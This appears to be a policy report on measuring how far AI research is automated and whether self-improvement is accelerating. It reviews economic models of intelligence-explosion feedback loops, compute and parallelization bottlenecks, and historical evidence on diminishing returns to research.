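# Measuring how much AI research is automated and how much each round of self-improvement gains, as a basis for policy

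## What is being measured, and why governments want to know

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems, which includes choosing questions, writing code, running experiments, training and evaluating models, and deciding what to release. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, now do much of this work with models they built earlier. Better models can take on more of it, so each generation might speed up development of the next. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, writing that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Parts of this feedback loop now exist, and economists, outside evaluators and the companies themselves have begun to measure it.

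Suppose a developer tells a government official that AI does most of its research. To judge whether progress is about to speed up, the official would need to know what the company counted, how much more its researchers get done with AI than without it, whether its models are improving faster than they used to, and whether the speed-up grows from one model to the next. The developer has only partly answered the first question and hasn't addressed the others.

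### One project, stage by stage

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates the work with a project the company published in April 2026. The project addressed a question from AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and wrote the scoring. Each method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (the floor) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (the ceiling).

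From there, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. They recovered 97% of the gap over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, whereas two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The last stage was to test whether the result was useful outside the experiment, and it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

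*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ranks such tasks from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. On Anthropic's project, the agents reached ideation, but people had already settled the strategy and supplied a clean numerical score, which much research lacks. Toner and colleagues call tasks "messy" when the specification is vague, the context is large or success is hard to measure, and they note that existing tests of AI systems contain few such tasks.

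So how much of this project did AI do? Counted by experiments designed, all of it. Counted by problems chosen, none.

### Four quantities

The *automation share* is the part of AI R&D that AI systems do, and it depends on the unit being counted. Lines of code are the easiest to count (Anthropic puts its own figure above 80% as of May 2026), and decisions are among the hardest. A high share need not mean faster R&D. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call R&D automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. A company that replaced its researchers with systems that only just met that standard, and spent no more than before, could report a share of 100% and no gain in output. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that people may keep doing automatable work for a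 while because of regulation or slow adoption.

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's output. Nobody directly observes what the same researcher would have produced without AI, so most figures come from asking people to imagine it.

*Acceleration* is the current rate of capability improvement divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. It describes the whole company and will usually be smaller than the uplift, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Suppose that labour makes up a third of research costs, roughly the share of researcher salaries in an estimate of training costs that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and that each 1% of extra labour adds a third of 1% to research output. Then quadrupling what every researcher can do multiplies output by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Capabilities also depend on the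 computing power used for training, which a coding assistant does not by itself increase.

Acceleration can have causes other than AI. The *AI-attributable* part is the part that would disappear if the developer could not use AI in its research.

The fourth quantity is the *change in gain from one cycle to the next*. A cycle is one round in which a model helps to build its successor, from the start of that work until the successor is in use in research. If one model made its developer's progress 20% faster, for example, the change in gain is how much more or less than 20% the next model added. A single measurement of the other three quantities cannot show this change.

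Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual staff and how much it speeds up a whole company can differ widely, as they did at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) compares the findings. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company as a whole had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80% of that acceleration to AI. Read most simply, the 80% implies that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their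 answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

### Amdahl's law

Part of the gap between the speed of a task and the speed of a company is plain arithmetic. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law: when only some of a job gets faster, the rest limits the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

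$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 80 days of work in a 100-day project 10 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the other 20 would remain, so speeding up those tasks alone can't make the project more than 5 times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
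|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

The last column matters most to an official. Going from 50% to 80% raises the limit from 2 to 5, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100. If AI does its part very quickly, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few percent of the work, and a company could do that with hardly any change in its headline automation share. The slow remainder might be human review, which Anthropic expects to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as its models write it. It might also be time spent waiting for training runs, which can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

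The law assumes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions, but in real research both change. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion on the forum LessWrong (colleagues disagree with him), argues that if non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If non-coding work used to fill half the day and coding now takes no time, the engineer can spend the whole day on non-coding work and finish twice as much overall, code included. An eightfold increase would require non-coding work to have filled no more than an eighth of the day, which is hard to believe because engineers also plan, review and interpret results. More likely, engineers now produce code that they would once have skipped.

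Anthropic's account fits that. It mentions exploratory tools and long-deferred cleanup, including over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. The fixes cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand, but without AI the company would have left them undone. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The list of tasks can also grow. In what Toner and colleagues call the expanding-pie model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs contributions AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very fast while people remain central to it.

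### A faster pace and a rising pace

An official who sees only a developer's current acceleration cannot tell whether it will speed up further, hold steady or slow down. For example, three developers might each have cut the time they need for a new generation of models from twelve months to six, which is an acceleration of 2. The first has found a better way of working and stays at six months. At the second, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the next four arrive within about a year, while the first developer needs two years to produce four. The third has used up the easy improvements, and its time per generation gradually rises back towards twelve months.

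Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the second case, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They also give two reasons why a rise in pace can be a temporary "growth spurt". One is that there may be little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, AI can at most double their efficiency. The other resembles Amdahl's law. When training has two necessary components and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for most of the cost, and further gains on the first make little difference.

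A large uplift does not settle which case applies. In their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic staff polled in spring 2026 estimated their uplift at about 4. The authors think this is very likely too high, but they accept it for the sake of argument and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the average gain is about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required an uplift of more than 9. The authors stress that the inputs are very uncertain and that the return per point has probably been rising, so a low average over the 16 points is compatible with a higher return at the end. Later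 polls gave higher estimates, but for stronger models, so each poll needs its own calculation.

Data may not settle the argument between people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that each group can fit contrary evidence into its view. The first group sees a bottleneck as a tooling problem that will soon go away. The second sees a rising automation share as a sign that AI is working through the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and expects progress to stall when those run out. A record of several successive cycles of self-improvement would test both views better than another automation figure would, but by the time it exists, much of the acceleration it was meant to warn of may already have happened.

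### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Public debate tends to use one phrase, "recursive self-improvement", for all of this. In a research note of July 2026, two researchers at METR sorted the ways people use it. Every use involves some feedback from models' capabilities to their improvement. Some people, among them Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. But Clark also separates this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs compounds, in a newsletter quoted by Cunningham (2026) in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

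From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, to mean feedback from the capability of AI systems to the making of better ones. It calls the two stronger conditions "self-sustaining acceleration" and "full automation". Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is already under way, so officials have to ask how strong it is rather than whether it exists. The METR researchers drew the same conclusion and stopped using the phrase as a technical term.

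Either of the two stronger conditions can hold without the other. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, although Good thought that the intelligence explosion would follow from the ultraintelligent machine. Progress may also speed up considerably while people are still involved. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

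### Decisions that depend on the figures

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if AI R&D were fully automated, returns to research stayed at their central historical estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. These are big assumptions, but legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Most of that evidence is inside AI companies, which often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that because most research happens inside the labs, outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a sense of how fast progress is accelerating. Anthropic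 nonetheless redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

A second decision is whether safety work needs more time or support than it is getting. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave fewer outputs that people can readily understand and less time to review them. AI can also speed up safety research, as in the project on weak supervisors. Other protections are limited by how fast people can do physical work. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. An acceleration figure for a whole company does not show whether its safety research is keeping up with its other research.

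The third decision is when stronger duties should begin. If they begin too late, the developer may already have systems that nobody can properly oversee. Chan and colleagues mention that starting too early could delay benefits and let a government use badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The starting point is already disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

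The choice of what to measure can change when a duty takes effect by years. A duty that began when AI wrote 80% of a developer's code would have applied to Anthropic by May 2026. A duty that began only at full autonomy would not have applied in October, when METR found AI working mostly as a research assistant under human control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the duty began when the pace of progress doubled, whether it applied would depend on where the true multiple falls between 1.3 and 3.

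## Economic models of the feedback loop

Better AI models speed up research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Charles Jones published an equation for these opposing effects in 1995 as a model of innovation in general, and much of the economics of AI self-improvement starts from it.

### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for the level of a developer's software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. When *A* doubles, the same chips go twice as far. Let *R* stand for research input, which for the moment just means the number of researchers. Software then improves at the proportional rate

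$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*, and *k* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. At 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

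While people do the research, software can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers grows too. The extra researchers offset the extra difficulty when λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio is the *returns parameter*, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If past progress was roughly steady, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the historical growth rate of software by that of research input.

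Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k'A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with a new constant *k′*. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* exceeds 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do everything. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant.

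The philosopher Toby Ord calls differential equations like this one a logical choice because physicists, engineers and economists already use them for feedback loops. He adds that other methods exist, and that self-improvement could produce important growth that falls short of an explosion. When *r* exceeds 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which is impossible in a real system, so modellers add a ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies such scenarios, assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation. Gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of AI progress.

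### Reading a series of cycle lengths

In a fully automated loop, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one. Raising β to 0.75 lowers *r* to 0.8, and each doubling then takes about 111% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take the times shown below.

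| Doubling of *A* | Length when *r* = 1.2 | Length when *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| 6th | 4.2 months | 10.1 months |
| 11th | 3.0 months | 17.0 months |

By the eleventh doubling, one developer is progressing nearly six times as fast as the other, but at the second the difference is still very small. The second doubling takes 12 days less than the first in one case and 20 days more in the other, and a company can easily move a release date by that much for commercial reasons. An official can therefore infer almost nothing about *r* from two cycle lengths, and would need five or six to begin to distinguish the cases.

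Cycle lengths are also comparable only if each cycle covers the same amount of improvement. A developer that waits for a bigger improvement before deploying a model will have longer cycles at the same underlying pace, so comparisons should use time per doubling, however the company defines a generation. The table also assumes a fixed stock of chips, which isn't true of leading developers. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That growth could shorten cycles even if AI did none of the research.

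Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do the whole job, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose research input jumps a hundredfold. With λ = 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times faster, and the next cycle is much shorter. This speedup is easy to misread. It would be the same whatever the value of β, so it doesn't show whether the loop will keep speeding up.

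But even if *r* is below 1, a society could go through an enormous change while the loop is slowing down. If β is 0.75, every doubling of software efficiency after the jump takes longer than the one before, yet the pace doesn't fall back to its old level until software has become 100 million times more efficient. That increase is within the range Forethought assumes to be possible.

### When people still do part of the research

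Full automation is the simplest case to analyse, but no developer has reached it. If people still do some of the work, and each 1% increase in AI labour adds *s*% to research input, then *R* grows as *A* to the power *s*, and the loop speeds up only if *s* × *r* exceeds 1. With *r* = 1.2, *s* must exceed about 0.83. If *s* were 0.8, each doubling would take a little over 1% longer than the last, a slowdown nobody could distinguish from steady progress.

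The quantity *s* differs from an automation share, so a developer can't calculate it by counting code or tasks. It can shrink while the list of automated tasks stays the same. Amdahl's law implies that if nobody can skip the human tasks, *s* falls towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant.

AI may also push the other way by continuing to take over tasks from people. As long as AI labour is more plentiful than the human labour it replaces, each newly automated task speeds up progress. Progress can accelerate this way even when *r* is below 1, but only until no tasks are left to automate. Acceleration during partial automation is therefore poor evidence about what a fully automated loop would do.

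### Labour and computing power

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. If the supply of experimental computing power is fixed, will a million extra researchers find better uses for it, or will they wait in a queue? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question into a standard economic formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

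$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *K* is computing power for research, *L* is the combined labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per researcher by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

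The difference is large. The table starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, and adds labour while computing power stays the same. The last column gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth once AI can replace human researchers.

| σ | Research input with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Software growth explodes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 | just under 2 | β < 0 |
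| 1 | 10 | 100 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| 2 | about 30 | about 2,550 | λ > β |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research input. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since a human workforce of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself. When σ is 1, an explosion is possible but needs higher returns, with *r* above 3 if labour's weight is one third. When σ is above 1, the condition is the same as in the simple model.

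These conditions describe the loop's long-run outcome. If σ is slightly below 1, research input can still grow a great deal before levelling off. At σ = 0.9, with the same equal weights, its ceiling is 512 times the starting level. Officials therefore need to know how strongly labour and computing power complement each other, as well as whether they do.

More labour can save computing power, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and test ideas at small scale before starting large runs. But they eventually have to run an experiment on a big model to find out whether an idea works there, and more labour doesn't replace that run. Whitfill and Wu model the second argument by counting experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. A laboratory with as much computing power for research as for training can run one such experiment, or a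 thousand if experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative.

Better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the large training run in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Forethought argues against the bottleneck by pointing out that past algorithmic improvements made experiments more efficient. Both positions are consistent with that history, but they differ on whether useful experiments must keep growing with the biggest models. The bottleneck would also ease if AI were better than people at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle the question, because the two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

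### How much work can run side by side

The hundredfold jump in research input made progress 16 times faster only because λ stayed at 0.6 throughout. The standard model assumes a constant λ, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, objects to this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell asks the reader to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them before starting the next round.

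He adds a new input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would include a good simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, raw research input or parallelization technology, limits progress.

If this technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the software frontier, a slower explosion still occurs. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell thinks full automation will probably still lead to an explosion, but that historical growth rates alone cannot settle the question. Those rates can be evidence against an explosion on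 fixed inputs, if software has grown more slowly than research input, but they can't show that one will occur.

AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time jump but not to remove the limit on how much parallel work can help. Copies also tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and his limit does not apply to gains in intelligence. To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

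### Training time and data

If training runs could never get shorter, they would set a minimum time between generations of AI, however quickly AI found better methods. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes tentatively that retraining would delay acceleration without stopping it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

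The delay could still be substantial. In a simulation in the same note, an initial training run of 100 days makes the software explosion take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in total unless the other parameters take very extreme values. With an initial run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long as without retraining, and more than seven months in total. Forethought describes this as rough work and has less confidence than usual in its methods. Trammell's argument also applies here, because part of every training run consists of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore can't shorten a run beyond a certain point, although faster chips can.

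*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of the loop separately from its delay, which is the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. In the model, some of the potential gain may be lost in between. A developer could have a strong loop and a long delay, and the shorter cycles would then appear well after the improvement that caused them.

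A related limit is that some improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the software level or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10 units, raising the software level from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more chips. Historical evidence suggests that much algorithmic progress has favoured large models. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such methods because they expected computing power to keep growing. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit it.

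Data could run short too. On one view that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering the text used in early training looks like a one-time gain, but AI systems could help produce material for later training, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring. A harder problem is that models might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. This matters less for AI research than for other work, because a model could improve at research without having learned every job. Forethought examined this and other data bottlenecks and was sceptical that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

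### A chain of elasticities

Each bottleneck described so far weakens some link between better software and faster research. Cunningham and colleagues draw these links as arrows in a diagram and give each arrow an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength. Where several loops lead back to the same improvements in software, they add the strengths of those loops.

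Their basic diagram has two loops. In the first, better software directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI systems more capable, and those systems then help to find improvements. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. In the notation used above, the direct effect has strength 1 − β, so the core loop has to be stronger than β. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, the core loop's strength is λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

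The method has the advantage of requiring only the current strength of each arrow, which a company might be able to measure. Nobody needs to know the full formula by which people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce progress, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone understands intelligence well enough to write that formula down. The strengths of the arrows can change, however, so a loop that passes the test today may fail it later.

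They split the loop into three links for their calibration and multiply them. The first is the return to research, which is the same ratio as *r*, the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research input. They take both to be tripling each year, which makes the return 1. The second is the response of capabilities to software. They base it on the historical relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The third is the effect of capabilities on research effort. They found almost no usable evidence for this link, so they worked out how strong it would have to be.

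With a return of 1, a doubling of software must roughly double research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. Spread over 4.5 points, that gives a threshold of about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the move to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. The paper's estimate of 9% a point gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56, below the required 1. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

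The threshold behind that conclusion changes a good deal with the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year once later stages of training are counted. If that figure replaces the threefold one, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% is enough to pass it. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would mean a lower return to each unit of it.

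A second way to estimate how much one index point adds to research effort gives more support to the paper's conclusion. The paper suggests treating more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of the old AI. Older research on that trade-off implies that one index point is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. Extra copies raise total research effort only in proportion to AI's share of research spending, so even at the upper end, AI researchers would have to account for about half of that spending for one point to add 15%. The paper has no data on that share, which its authors think is still low. A weakness of this estimate is that the trade-off comes from studies of different tasks and older models.

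In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of higher capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The paper dates from 15 September 2026 and draws on a poll from the spring, so its calibration does not include METR's later findings at Anthropic.

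Even a loop that passed the test might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Models could become very good at optimising code that a computer can check, and so speed up their own development, while improving far less at work with vague goals. They think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. Officials would miss it if they tracked only productivity statistics.

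### Revenue and other industries

The models above hold the number of chips fixed or take its growth as given. In practice, better AI models earn more money, and developers spend it on chips and data, which make the next models better. If a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by *a*%, and spending 1% more on training compute and data raises capability by *b*%, the strength of this loop is *a* × *b*. When the product exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. Developers currently get much of their budget from investors, so expected revenue may matter as much as actual revenue.

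Cunningham and colleagues leave such loops out of their calibration because the loops work more slowly than those in software. Including them would lower the 15% threshold, since the core loop would no longer be the only source of acceleration. Physical and political limits have the opposite effect. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

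*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, also includes other industries. In its model, better technology in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which in turn help improve software. Higher output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

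The effects of each sector's progress on itself and on the other sectors can be arranged in a matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Suppose that 1% better software raises the monthly amount of new software progress by 0.8% and of new chip progress by 0.3%, and that 1% better chips raise chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either sector alone has a strength of 0.8, so its growth would fade. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each rises by 1.1%. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and growth in both sectors accelerates. Someone who tested software research with chips held fixed would wrongly conclude that no explosion was possible.

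In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with automating 5% of research in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite, so the date is better read as a sign of very rapid acceleration than as a forecast. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, so both papers can be right. Davidson and colleagues' working paper appeared in April 2026, and both papers predate METR's findings at Anthropic.

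Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which a single measurement of the automation share cannot show.

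## Historical data on diminishing returns to research

The returns parameter *r* compares two growth rates, so anyone with a long enough record of research input and results can try to estimate it. Economists have studied such records for computer chips, crops, medicine and, more recently, software. Research got harder in almost every field they examined. For AI software, though, the uncertainty range for *r* usually includes 1, the value that separates a fully automated loop that speeds up from one that slows down.

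### Chips, corn and cancer

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by *S*, the effective number of researchers working on it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot A/A}{S}$$

If a thousand researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and later it takes two thousand to do the same, research productivity has halved. *S* is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A less talented researcher on lower pay counts as less than one researcher.

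Bloom and colleagues' main case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014 while research effort in the industry grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The version published in the American Economic Review in 2020 keeps this figure.

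The factor depends on how firms' spending is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers it to 8. Counting only Intel and AMD raises it to 352, because Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and grew much larger afterwards.

The same method gives declines nearly everywhere else. In the table, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so the last column is 1 divided by β.

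| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research, 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

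Chip research had the mildest diminishing returns in the study, although the first column of figures alone makes them look worse than those of the economy as a whole. Its productivity fell quickly because the industry kept adding researchers and got a great deal of progress in return. Even with the Intel and AMD count, *r* for chips is about 2.6. Output per researcher can therefore fall even when *r* is far above 1, so a developer that reports such a fall hasn't shown that its feedback loop is weak.

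Returns can also change direction within a field. The gain from each published clinical trial on cancer rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. AI is a young field, so its returns might still be rising, which a model with a constant β would miss.

### What counts as an idea

These calculations define an "idea" as an advance that raises a technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that this choice of unit decides the result. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is instead defined as adding a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, and the transistor counts fit that definition equally well. The critics also call the units inconsistent,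 because the original study measures crop yields in percentages and life expectancy in years, although both grew roughly linearly. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

Percentages are the right unit for the feedback loop, because halving the computing power that an AI researcher needs doubles the automated workforce, whether the saving came from one large idea or many small ones. The objection has more force when the output of research is a test score. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from Epoch AI, warns that it may be unclear whether to put a series into the growth equation as it stands, as its logarithm or as its exponential. Its rule is to pick the form in which exponentially growing input eventually produces exponentially growing output. A capability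 index has no natural unit, so an analyst must make this choice before estimating *r* from one.

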